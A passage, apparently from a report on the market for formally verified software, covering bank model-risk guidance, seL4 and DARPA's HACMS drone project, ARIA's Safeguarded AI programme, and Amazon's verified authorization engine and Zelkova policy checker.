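Large banks therefore had to employ people who could question a supplier's evidence, which is much of what makes a buyer technically able. But those people were mainly statisticians, and they learned to ask for statistical evidence. A lending model's main job is to predict the rate at which borrowers with a certain score will default. Nobody can prove that prediction from the model's code, because the default rate depends on what borrowers do.

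On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with more permissive guidance, published in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps validation and the review of vendor products. It says that it sets no enforceable standards, that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, and that it will mostly matter to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it also streamlines supervisors' expectations for how banks validate vendor models.

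The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank bought a language model together with a proven program that checks the model's answers against fixed lending rules, the guidance would cover neither. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, complains that the AI exclusion leaves bankers alone to sort out the risks of agents.

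The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a recent presidential order. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to look at the consequences of a failure, the system's freedom to act and the quality of human oversight, and to pay less attention to how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

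The framework's "assurance" section covers testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit. A bank could include a proof in its documentation, but the proof would not replace any of the listed items. The framework also creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) observes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

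According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC's framework recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when its answers vary or when updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications alter its behaviour. This is less encouraging for anyone selling proofs about language models, because those proofs would have the same problem.

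### What banks ask of AI vendors

Banks often know less about the AI they buy than the model-risk rules would suggest. In a 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 46 per cent of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, while 34 per cent claimed a complete one. Firms attributed the gaps in their understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which made up a third of all uses.

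Some banks do demand better evidence. In April 2025, JPMorgan Chase's head of information security, Patrick Opet, published an open letter telling software suppliers to put security ahead of new features. He wanted continuous evidence that their controls worked, because he thought annual compliance checks were not enough. Advocates of verified AI hope a large buyer will demand something close to this. But Opet did not ask for formal proof, and a supplier could meet his demands with monitoring, logs and frequent tests.

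Lawyers advising banks after the OCC framework concentrate on contracts. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* summarises the law firm Polsinelli's recommendations, which include audit rights, limits on using customer data for training, notice of important changes and liability for unauthorised actions. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) says examiners may look at whether a contract settles who pays when the AI causes harm. Neither report lists formal proof, though some private contracts may require more than advisers recommend or examiners may ask about.

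The preference makes sense for a bank that remains responsible for the systems it buys. If an AI agent sends money to the wrong account, a liability clause lets the bank recover some of the loss, whatever caused it. A proof that the agent cannot exceed its permissions would prevent some of those losses, but not the ones from permitted payments to the wrong person. The vendor can also give notice of changes at almost no cost.

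The rules on vendors may still change. The Consumer Bankers Association (2026) brought together banks, AI and cloud companies, and current and former regulators to recommend changes to vendor supervision. The OCC proposed new guidance on the subject in September 2026. The final version could give banks a reason to ask for proofs if it let a verified control replace part of a vendor review.

### A cruising altitude and a loan application

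A network that recommends a cruising altitude has numerical inputs, such as weight, temperature and wind, and one numerical output. Its designer can therefore write down useful properties. If N(x) is the altitude the network recommends for conditions x, and c(x) is the highest altitude the aircraft can safely hold in those conditions, one requirement is

N(x) ≤ c(x) for every x in the permitted range.

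In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties like this for networks in a system that warns drones of possible collisions. They examined 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. For most of them, they proved that the network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For one network, they found a case that violated a different property.

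Engineers could enforce the altitude limit without a proof about the network by adding a line of ordinary code that replaces any recommendation above c(x) with c(x). That line is easy to prove correct. A proof about the network is more useful for a property that compares its answers to different inputs, because checking one answer at a time can't establish such a property. An example is that a change of 100 kilograms in the estimated weight never moves the recommendation by more than 1,000 feet.

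Proving the two properties would rule out some dangerous or erratic advice, and the engineers and the regulator could agree on which advice that was. The proofs would not show that the recommended altitude saves fuel, which is the airline's reason for buying the product, so Collins would still need to test that on realistic flights.

A bank might use a language model to read a loan application, including payslips and a letter explaining a missed payment, and draft a decision. The bank wants the model to treat applicants fairly, recommend loans they will repay and give the true reasons for a refusal. American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons they were refused.

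Repayment depends on events after the decision, and a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Fairness has several competing definitions. One might require that changing only the applicant's sex leaves the decision the same, but a letter can reveal sex through a name, a school or a mention of maternity leave. An engineer would have to define which letters count as differing only in the applicant's sex. The true reason for the draft is even harder to establish, because the model's written explanation may not match the calculation that produced its recommendation.

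A conventional credit score would be much easier to specify because its inputs are numbers, and the lender can require that a higher income never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. Lenders can build some scoring models so that this holds automatically. Free text and broad goals are the main obstacles to proof in the loan example, and they would also be obstacles if an airline asked a language model to write advice for pilots.

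In the loan example, supervisors look at who makes the decision. PYMNTS reports that the OCC's framework puts instant credit decisions in the highest of four risk levels. If the model only drafts and an employee decides, the employee needs the skill, information and authority to reject the draft, and just clicking "approve" does not count as oversight. This gives the bank much more reason to pay for trained reviewers than for a proof.

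### Financial rules that can be proved

Some of a bank's work follows precise rules. For example, only certain employees may open a customer's file. A borrower may have to be over 18, and a lender may refuse any loan whose payments exceed 40 per cent of income. Ordinary software can enforce these rules on a language model's draft, and engineers can verify that software. Amazon's logic-checked AI product works on a similar principle. A person or program still has to read the borrower's income correctly from the payslip, and the rules don't determine which eligible applicants should get a loan.

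There are real precedents for this kind of proof in finance. In the 1990s, National Westminster Bank developed Mondex, a form of electronic cash that people could pass directly from one card to another. Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock (2000) describe the formal work in *An Electronic Purse*. If B is the total balance on all cards and L is the total recorded as lost in interrupted payments, the design had to ensure that

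B never rises, and B + L stays the same

when cards pay each other. The first rule stops a payment from creating money, and the second stops money from disappearing without a record. The proof that the payment protocol obeyed both ran to about 200 pages.

The bank had strong reasons to pay for this. The cards exchanged money without contacting a central computer, so a flaw in the protocol could have let people create money that the bank had to honour. The two rules were also short and did not depend on how customers behaved. Mondex won the highest grade in the European scheme that preceded the Common Criteria, but it never became popular with shoppers.

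Trading systems offer similar opportunities. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (Passmore and Ignatovich, 2017) describes a model of the published rules that a UBS private share-trading venue used to rank its customers' orders. Passmore and Ignatovich, whose company sold verification tools to financial firms, used their tool to find a case in which one order ranked ahead of a second, and the second ahead of a third, but the first did not rank ahead of the third. Testing whether the software followed the rules would have missed this defect, because it was in the rules themselves.

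Trading limits are easier to specify than either of these. Since 2011, an American rule has required brokers with direct access to stock markets to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. In 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls in its first case under the rule.

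Even here, proof does not reduce what the regulator requires of a broker. The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to enforce the limits, a regular review of how well they work, and an annual certificate from the chief executive. A broker that formally verified its order-blocking software would still need the review and the certificate, so it would have to justify the cost of the proof by the losses it expected to avoid.

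## State research programmes that pay for verified systems

A bank or an aircraft maker pays for a proof if it expects to save money or avoid losses, but a state research agency can pay for one just to find out whether it is possible. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and ARIA, its younger British counterpart, have both done this for software that has to resist attack.

An agency stops paying when its research contract ends, whereas a buyer who uses the product has to pay again when the product changes. Research can still lead to purchases by making a product cheaper or removing doubts about whether it works, but whether it has done so becomes clear only after the research funding ends.

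### seL4, a kernel with proven code

DARPA's best-known experiment relied on seL4, a small operating-system kernel from NICTA, an Australian laboratory funded mainly with public money. NICTA completed the kernel's main proof in 2009.

The kernel keeps programs apart with capabilities, which are permissions that it stores where programs can't alter them. Suppose a drone's camera program may write to one area of memory, while the flight program uses another area, m. Whenever the camera program tries to reach something new, the kernel checks for a matching permission. An attacker who takes over the camera program through a bug gains only that program's permissions. The proof shows that if the camera program has no permission to write to m, and no way of getting one, then no sequence of requests it makes can change m.

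The Orange Book's A1 class required a proof about the design only. For seL4, as the National Academies explain, engineers proved that the C code does only what an abstract model allows, and that the binary the processor runs does only what the C code allows. Security properties of the model therefore also hold for the binary. Boyer and Moore wanted this kind of proof about running code in 1985.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, puts the work on the verified kernel at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is fewer than two lines per person per working day, slower than the 1987 estimate of two to six, although the team was also developing methods and tools. The proofs were 200,000 lines long when the kernel was released and have since grown to more than a million lines, most of them written by hand.

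Klein and colleagues, who built the kernel, gave examples in a 2009 paper of how much work it took to reverify the kernel after a change. A new function that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions that the proof used throughout, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A supplier therefore can't estimate how much work it will take to reverify a release from the number of lines changed.

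### How HACMS rebuilt a drone

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, tested whether formal methods could protect real vehicles. Its managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, described it in *The HACMS program* (2017). The researchers began with an ordinary commercial quadcopter. A red team paid by DARPA to attack the vehicles could crash the operator's ground station and take control of the drone in flight.

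The researchers then rewrote the flight software. Galois created a restricted programming language that rules out the usual memory errors, and Rockwell Collins led the modelling of how the components fitted together. After 18 months, the researchers claimed to have proved that the software was memory safe and ignored messages that were malformed or lacked valid authentication. They also claimed that every good message reaching the radio would get to the motor controller. This last property was necessary because a drone that ignored its operator completely would satisfy the others.

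The red team then had six weeks with the full source code, which few real attackers would have, and found no security flaws.

Later, the drone got a separate mission computer running seL4. One compartment on it held ordinary Linux and the camera software, both unverified. DARPA let the red team start with full control of this compartment, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The team could damage the compartment but couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight.

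### Boeing's helicopter

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, was a harder case because it already had a large body of software. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how the engineers changed this software gradually. They first put the mission computer's unmodified Linux system into one compartment on seL4. This gave little protection by itself, since an attacker who got into Linux still controlled everything there. The engineers then gave the untrusted camera software its own compartment and moved critical functions out of Linux into small, separate programs.

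In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while under attack from hostile camera software and a virus on a USB stick, which simulated one plugged in by a maintenance worker. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. The safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

The flight is impressive evidence that a proven kernel can contain an attack, but the proof covered only a small part of the helicopter. Nobody had verified Linux, the camera software or the aircraft as a whole. The kernel's proof depends on the processor working correctly and the engineers granting the right permissions. If they had let the camera program write to the flight program's memory, seL4 would have allowed it. The proof also does not cover secrets that leak through timing.

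The quadcopter's guarantees had similar gaps. An enemy could jam the radio, send false GPS signals or steal the operator's key without violating any property the researchers had proved.

### Why few weapons programmes followed

Few weapons programmes have adopted these methods, partly because they lack people trained in them. The National Academies found that most developers of the best-known verified systems had or were working towards a doctorate in a related field. Proof also works best on software designed for it, but many weapons run on old code. Military software often has to work with sensors and motors under strict time limits, so engineers have to model the physical parts too.

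Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust provide some of the benefit of verification at a lower cost. They prevent the memory errors behind many of the worst vulnerabilities, and programmers can learn Rust in a few months. As Google moved Android development to such languages, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent over six years. Rust can't guarantee that a drone ignores unauthenticated commands, but a programme manager with a fixed budget may reasonably choose it because it doesn't require specialists.

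Program size is less of an obstacle to verification than it was. iFACTS, the British air traffic control system, has 250,000 lines of code and has been in service since 2011. Its tools could prove more than 150,000 conditions automatically in about three hours, whereas the tools for the SHOLIS helicopter system sometimes needed hours or days for one procedure. The designers of iFACTS planned for proof from the start by using a restricted language and setting fixed limits, such as the maximum number of aircraft the system would handle.

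The National Academies concluded that formal methods had become practical, but that assurance is hard to put into a system specification. A ministry that requires a drone to fly 50 kilometres can check this with a test flight, but no test flight can establish that the drone is secure.

Requiring a proof doesn't remove this difficulty, because the programme office still needs people who can choose the property to prove and interpret the result. The British Ministry of Defence lacked such people on the SHOLIS project.

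### Proof for ordinary programmers

DARPA's newer programme, PROVERS, is meant to reduce the need for specialists. It pays teams to add proof tools to the systems that programmers already use to build and test software, so that programmers can check the proofs whenever they change the code. The teams are also trying to make it easier to repair proofs that a change has broken, which would lower the cost of reverification.

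BAE Systems, one of the world's largest arms manufacturers, has a $6 million contract under PROVERS. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, that pays for 24 person-years of work, slightly less than verifying seL4 took. The contract does not commit the Pentagon to buying anything that BAE verifies. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads another team that works with seL4. The team has mainly published tools, including one that generates code for seL4 from a model of the system.

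Project Everest, which Microsoft and INRIA began in 2016, is a good precedent for fitting proof into existing habits. Specialists proved code in a research language and then translated it into readable C, which product teams could review, compile and debug as usual. The verified cryptography went into the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, and their developers did not have to learn the proof tools. Microsoft used a related tool for the part of its Hyper-V software that handles network traffic between virtual machines, and this code also ran faster.

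Everest's engineers could offer product teams speed as well as security. The National Academies think this combination is why formal methods have spread at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, where customers already expected critical code to be secure. It might also help sell formal methods to weapons programmes, if proofs let contractors update software with less retesting.

In recommendation 3-4, the National Academies proposed that DARPA fund formal-methods engineers and place them in selected programmes. Programme offices would gain skills they lack without paying for them. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has acted on this advice. DARPA had already started a similar effort, the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, which works with the armed services to apply formal-methods tools to military systems.

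DARPA-funded engineers could help a programme complete its first proof, but accepting free help wouldn't make the programme a customer. Once DARPA's money ran out, the programme office would have to decide whether to pay the engineers itself, and that decision would be much better evidence of demand.

### ARIA's original plan

Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. The agency's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, was meant to show businesses and public services that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, a broader goal than HACMS's aim of protecting vehicles from hackers. David Dalrymple, lead author on "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", directed the programme and set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI*.

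The plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for describing systems and checking proofs, a machine-learning organisation would develop AI that could use the tools, and other teams would apply the result in particular industries. The product would be a "gatekeeper". For example, an AI might propose which power stations to run the next day, with a proof that the schedule kept the grid within safe limits according to a mathematical model. The gatekeeper would pass on the schedule only after checking that the proof was valid. ARIA (2024) hoped that a working demonstration would change how people thought about AI safety.

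Nine research teams had funding for the applications part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's page of funding calls, *Safeguarded AI*, gives energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples of intended uses. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and used what it learned to choose promising applications. This was useful market research, but describing a problem in an interview doesn't commit anyone to paying for a solution.

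### What ARIA cancelled, and why

In June 2025 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for the machine-learning organisation, which was to receive £18 million. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme before choosing a winner and gave the money to the mathematical tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November, Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants.

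ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for applications in physical systems, such as energy grids, but let the existing projects finish. ARIA's main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says the original plan was to demonstrate a safer way of supplying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous models openly available, which ARIA believes events have ruled out.

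Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director when he became an adviser, also gives a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026. She writes that the original hope was to build international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. She now thinks such an agreement is less likely to come in time.

If the law allowed powerful AI on the power grid only behind a gatekeeper, every grid operator that wanted the AI would need a gatekeeper. Without that law, an operator can buy an ordinary model, so the gatekeeper has to be worth its extra cost. ARIA cancelled the second round before grid operators or drug companies had a finished product to buy, and it did not say that they had rejected the idea. A supplier therefore can't learn from the programme whether these buyers would have paid.

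### Grants for software and a contract for attacks

The applications part of Safeguarded AI now focuses on cybersecurity. AI has made it easier to find and exploit flaws in software, and ARIA wants to use AI to prove that important software doesn't have them. It offered £20 million in May 2026 and has since announced eight projects worth £22 million. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

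The projects work in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, and an independent red team attacks it for a week. The builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing their next target. As in HACMS, the attackers can see how the system works and can look for threats that the builders left out of the specification.

One target that ARIA suggests is the control software for a private network built on WireGuard, a widely used encryption protocol. Write R(d, s) if device d can reach server s, and A(d, s) if the company's current policy allows it. The team would have to prove that

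R(d, s) implies A(d, s) for every device d and server s,

and that this remains true when the company adds a device, changes a key or withdraws someone's access. A laptop that could still reach the payroll server after its owner had left the company would violate the rule. The proof would take the encryption itself for granted. It would also do nothing about an administrator who registered a thief's laptop as an employee's.

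ARIA lists operators of critical infrastructure among the intended end users and calls their adoption of verified components the programme's "ultimate test of success". It is especially interested in parts that can be added to existing systems, because a water company can't easily shut down its equipment and replace all the software. ARIA will release the mathematical tools for free, and Dalrymple expected AI companies to use them to train models that are better at proof.

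ARIA pays the builders and the red team on different terms. The builders receive research funding and own what they make, but they have to publish their specifications and proofs. If they have taken no steps towards selling or deploying a verified system within a year of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require them to release the system as open source. So ARIA is funding the verified software in the hope that someone else will buy it. It buys the red team's attacks under a commercial service contract that ties payments to deliverables.

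ARIA estimates that a robust solution to the purely technical part of cybercrime would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. Even if that figure is right, it supports public funding better than it predicts sales, because much of the benefit would go to people who had not paid for the software. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann still lists among its open questions how verified software will get into real use and how the free tools will be maintained.

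### Who has paid for seL4 again

seL4 has had much longer to find buyers, and there have been some repeat purchases, though not many. Its most successful early competitor was a close relative. Open Kernel Labs, a company that came out of NICTA, got a related but unverified kernel into more than a billion phones. The phone makers evidently did not need a proof.

seL4 became free, open-source software in 2014. Its industrial users include Boeing, Collins Aerospace and the engineering firm DornerWorks, all of which do defence work, and the Chinese carmaker NIO, which uses it in its vehicles. These companies may spend a lot on adapting the kernel, but they didn't have to pay for the original proof, so their use of seL4 is weak evidence that they would have paid for it. The proofs apply only to certain processors and settings, so a company that uses any other configuration is running an unverified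 version.

A few organisations have paid to extend seL4's proofs. HENSOLDT Cyber, part of a German defence electronics group, funded verification for RISC-V processors, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has supported proofs for 64-bit Arm chips. Both wanted a verified kernel on particular hardware and paid for the missing proof, as a customer would pay for a new version of a product. DARPA has also funded work on seL4 several times, but through research contracts.

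Money from these customers did not replace seL4's original funding. In 2021 CSIRO, the Australian science agency that had taken over NICTA's work, stopped supporting the research group behind the kernel. Some of the group's leading members founded Proofcraft, a company to maintain and extend the proofs for paying customers. Proofcraft also works on PROVERS, so part of its business still depends on DARPA's research budget.

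## Amazon Web Services as a buyer of its own proofs

Proofcraft needs customers to pay for the upkeep of seL4's proofs, but when Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, verifies software that it runs, it pays for the proof itself and keeps any savings. In its best-documented project, AWS replaced the program that controls access to its customers' data. The main account is *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, who all worked on the project at Amazon.

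### What the engine decides

AWS customers write policies stating which users may take which actions on which data. A hospital's policy might let its doctors read the files in a folder of scans. When a user or program makes a request, AWS's authorization engine checks it against the relevant policies. The engine allows the request only if at least one policy allows it and none denies it, so it refuses any request that no policy covers.

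The engine protects more than 200 AWS services and makes over a billion decisions a second. At that rate, an error affecting one request in a trillion would occur about every 17 minutes.

The old engine was a Java program that had been in use for about a decade. Every change went through several rounds of review, tests and attacks by outside security testers. Even so, its engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not alter a decision some customer relied on. In 2019 they decided they needed more assurance, and they spent four years building a new engine that behaved the same way and came with a proof. They had considered verifying the old Java code directly, but the tools of the time worked poorly with its error handling and changing data.

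### A specification recovered from old code

The old engine had no formal specification, so the engineers read its code and documentation and wrote one. They used Dafny, a language for writing a program, its specification and the proof together. The main rule took only a few lines, but the details were harder to specify. For example, a policy may cover every file whose name fits the pattern photo-*.jpg, where the star stands for any characters, and the specification has to define exactly which names fit.

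The engineers made the specification executable so that they could test it and the old engine on the same generated policies and requests. Almost all random requests would have been refused, so the engineers wrote generators that made requests likely to match a policy. After about three person-months, this work had exposed 13 differences, which they corrected in the specification. They also proved 52 statements about the specification, such as that a single denial overrides any number of permissions.

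The specification was too slow to use in production. Matching a name against a pattern could take a time that grew exponentially with their length. The engineers therefore wrote a fast version, also in Dafny, and proved that

fast(p, r) = spec(p, r) for all policies p and every request r.

Much of this proof was automatic. Dafny uses an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove a logical formula or find values that make it false, and the engineers add hints where the solver fails. The specification and proofs took 11,570 lines, and the implementation took 2,751.

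The proof shows that the new engine's code agrees with the specification, but it can't show that the new engine agrees with the old one, since nobody had proved anything about the old one.

AWS needed Java, and Dafny's standard translator produced Java that was slow and hard to read. The engineers wrote their own translator, whose output resembles handwritten code. This let the people who ran the old engine review the new one without learning Dafny, which helped win their approval. The translator itself has not been proved correct, but the engineers tested it on random programs and found several bugs.

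### A quadrillion comparisons with live traffic

Throughout 2023 AWS ran the new engine as a "shadow". The new engine received real requests and AWS compared its answers with the old engine's, but used only the old engine's answers. The engineers began with 0.1 per cent of requests and worked up to all of them.

They found seven kinds of mismatch, all caused by mistakes or gaps in the specification. In one case, they had left milliseconds out of the specification to simplify it, assuming nobody would need that precision. The old engine did count milliseconds, so the two engines could disagree about a request that arrived within a fraction of a second of a policy's deadline. The proof was valid, but it showed that the code met a slightly wrong specification.

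The eighth version of the new engine agreed with the old one on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days' traffic at a billion a second. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024, kept the old one running in the background for a month to compare results, found no differences and turned it off.

The new engine cut the average delay by 65 per cent, making it about three times as fast. Some of this gain would probably have come from any careful rewrite. The proof helped with the rest, because engineers could try an optimisation during the trial, prove that it changed no decision and include it in the next version. Amazon doesn't publish absolute times, but if each decision had taken ten microseconds of processor time, a billion decisions a second would have kept 10,000 processor cores busy. A 65 per cent cut would have freed 6,500 of them.

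### Faster changes as the reason to pay

Advocates of formal methods had argued for decades that proof was the best or only way to get enough assurance. The National Academies explain that this rarely persuaded managers, who could see the cost of a proof but could not quantify the added assurance. Amazon's team instead argued that proof would let AWS make changes sooner at the same level of assurance, since AWS already required high assurance for this engine and was paying for reviews and tests to achieve it.

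This makes frequent releases an advantage for Amazon. A supplier that sells assurance as an extra has to pay for reverification with each release, which is why monthly releases were so damaging in the break-even calculation. Amazon also has to redo proofs, but each time it may avoid some of the ordinary checking. Suppose that checking a change costs $1 million without a proof and $400,000 with one. Each change then saves $600,000, so a $12 million proof pays for itself after twenty changes, and a team that makes changes more often recovers the money sooner. Airbus similarly saves money on unit tests, but it needs a regulator's agreement to drop them, whereas Amazon can decide for itself how much checking is enough.

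Amazon has not published figures like these. Chakarov and colleagues say only that the effort was divided evenly among the verified program, the translator and testing. They don't give the cost or the number of engineers, though the paper has 38 authors.

There is also little evidence that changes became faster. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization* (McLaughlin 2022) presented faster change as the main benefit two years before the engine went into service, so the claim was then largely a forecast. Chakarov and colleagues report that the team has since made changes "swiftly", but not how many or how long they took. The National Academies quote Chakarov and colleagues' paper, so their account is not independent confirmation.

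At first the proofs slowed the team down. Most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to it, and repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The engineers rewrote the most fragile proofs and added automatic warnings, which reduced the number of fragile steps from 41 to 4. Amazon therefore had to make reverification easier before it could benefit from the proofs.

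### EverParse at Microsoft

Microsoft made a similar calculation with EverParse, the tool behind the verified network code in its Hyper-V software. EverParse generates parsers, which are programs that find where each part of an incoming message begins and ends. Suppose an attacker sends 20 bytes of text in a message labeled as containing 500. A parser that doesn't check the length would also read the next 480 bytes of memory, which might hold another customer's data. A parser proven never to read past the end of a message can't make this error.

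The Hyper-V component has to read data quickly from sources Microsoft can't trust, so it needed high assurance whether or not it had a proof. According to the National Academies, the proof let engineers optimise the code further than they would otherwise have dared.

Microsoft then used EverParse for other components that read messages. These later uses are better evidence of demand than the first, because the engineers involved could see what a verified parser had done for Hyper-V.

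### What Amazon has that most buyers lack

Few companies could copy the authorization project. A bank that makes a thousand access decisions a day would gain almost nothing from making them three times as fast. Amazon also had the necessary specialists. Its formal-methods group had more than 20 people, according to AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018), and one member of the authorization team, Rustan Leino, created Dafny.

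The task was unusually well suited to verification. The engine takes in policies and a request and gives one of three answers, and AWS wanted the new engine to give the same answers as the old one. The generated program is only 3,303 lines long. The engineers could also find errors in their specification by checking it against the old engine's answers, which a company building something new could not do.

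Even Amazon doesn't verify all its software this thoroughly. For ShardStore, which stores customers' files on disk, it chose "lightweight formal methods" (Amazon Science, *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning*), which stop short of a full proof of the code.

### How Zelkova tells whether a bucket is public

Even a perfect engine will enforce a bad policy. Many AWS customers keep files in "buckets", online storage areas with their own access policies. University College London's *Automated Reasoning for Amazon Cloud Security* reports that in 2017 about 7 per cent of customers of this storage service had buckets open to anyone, and that one result was a leak of over 198 million American voters' names and addresses.

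AWS built a tool called Zelkova to find such mistakes. AWS gives the example of a customer who wants to keep one account, a, out of a bucket but accidentally writes a policy that lets in everyone except a. Zelkova turns the policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows:

P: (bucket = test-bucket) and (user ≠ a).

Zelkova then compares P with Q, a reference policy that gives anonymous users access to the bucket. An SMT solver tries to prove that P allows every request that Q allows. Here it succeeds, because an anonymous user is not account a, so Zelkova reports that the bucket is public. If the customer had allowed only requests from the company's own network, the solver would have found an anonymous request that Q allows and P refuses.

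It is harder to decide whether a policy is public when it admits a very large range of internet addresses. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek et al., 2024) explains that Zelkova treats such a policy as public if the number of addresses exceeds a threshold. Amazon wanted a definition of "public" that required no information from the customer, so that anyone could block public access with one click.

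Customers can also check rules of their own. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) gives the example of a university policy that lets everyone read a course's files but bars students from the exam answers. An administrator checks whether anyone outside the university's network can read the files. Strangers can read all of them, even the exam answers, because the policy withholds those only from students.

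Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99 per cent of a million such questions in under 160 milliseconds each. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time. It analyses policies individually, but a real decision may depend on several kinds of policy at once. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool that accounts for how these policies interact.

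### What outside customers wanted

Amazon used Zelkova itself to scan its staff's accounts for unsafe policies. AWS says it also worked with "enterprise and regulated customers" who adopted the tool, and it quotes one of them, the large hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Bridgewater's security experts wrote down once what its policies must never allow, such as a route for taking data out of the company, and then applied those rules automatically to every relevant policy. This replaced slow, error-prone human reviews.

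Bridgewater was therefore a technically able buyer that wrote its own specifications. It valued the assurance, but it also wanted to save its experts' time, as Amazon's own engineers did. A Goldman Sachs developer quoted by University College London also praised both better security and faster feedback for programmers.

Amazon and the university of Byron Cook, Zelkova's leading researcher, chose to publish these endorsements. They show that financial firms used the tool, but not that the firms asked for proof, influenced the tool's design or paid extra. High Scalability's *How do you explain the unreasonable effectiveness of cloud security?* summarises a talk in which Cook claimed that provable security makes customers adopt AWS faster. If so, Amazon might recover what it spends on proofs through ordinary cloud sales, but it has not published figures that would test this.

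Stedi, a start-up that stores its customers' data on AWS, wanted to prove that its own employees could never read that data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the checker it built with Z3, Microsoft's free solver. According to Stedi, an intern designed and implemented the checker. So at least one small company outside Amazon wanted such a proof, and could get it for much less than a verified authorization engine would cost.

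*Access Control Verification for Everyone*, a talk about another AWS tool, IAM Access Analyzer, acknowledges that most customers want security but can't write the specification. The tool works out who can access what and lists the permissions it finds, so the customer only has to identify the ones that aren't intentional.

Some practitioners doubt that customers need proof for this. The talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* describes a simplified version of Zelkova that the speakers built, and concludes that formal guarantees were "likely unnecessary" for the problem. A simple search for suspicious patterns would probably catch the most common mistakes, but it could miss subtler ones. Backes and colleagues show two nearly identical policies that seem to accept messages only from a named source. One of them applies this condition only if a message states its source, so it also accepts messages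 that state none.

AWS also offers customers Cedar, a language for writing access rules in their own applications. Its engineers proved properties of a mathematical model of Cedar, wrote the program itself by hand and tested whether it matched the model. Chakarov and colleagues say this gives less assurance than the proof for AWS's own engine, although the summary of a 2024 talk on the AWS website calls Cedar "proven-correct". *Cedar the access control building block that's perfectly timed for AI agents*, an article in the trade publication The Stack, praises the product but tells readers not to be "put off by 'formally verified'".

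## Automated Reasoning checks and the companies that buy AI

Zelkova analyses access policies that customers have already written in a formal language, but most company policies and chatbots' answers about them are in ordinary prose. AWS offers Automated Reasoning checks for this harder case. The product could block a wrong refund answer like the shop chatbot's. It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for companies that build applications on AI models.

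AWS previewed Automated Reasoning checks in December 2024 and made them generally available in August 2025. In its preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. The checks produce proofs, but each proof depends on language models translating the policy and the answer correctly.

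### How a leave policy becomes logic

Suppose a company has a one-sentence policy that an employee who has completed 12 months of service, not counting unpaid leave, may take paid parental leave if she gives at least 30 days' notice.

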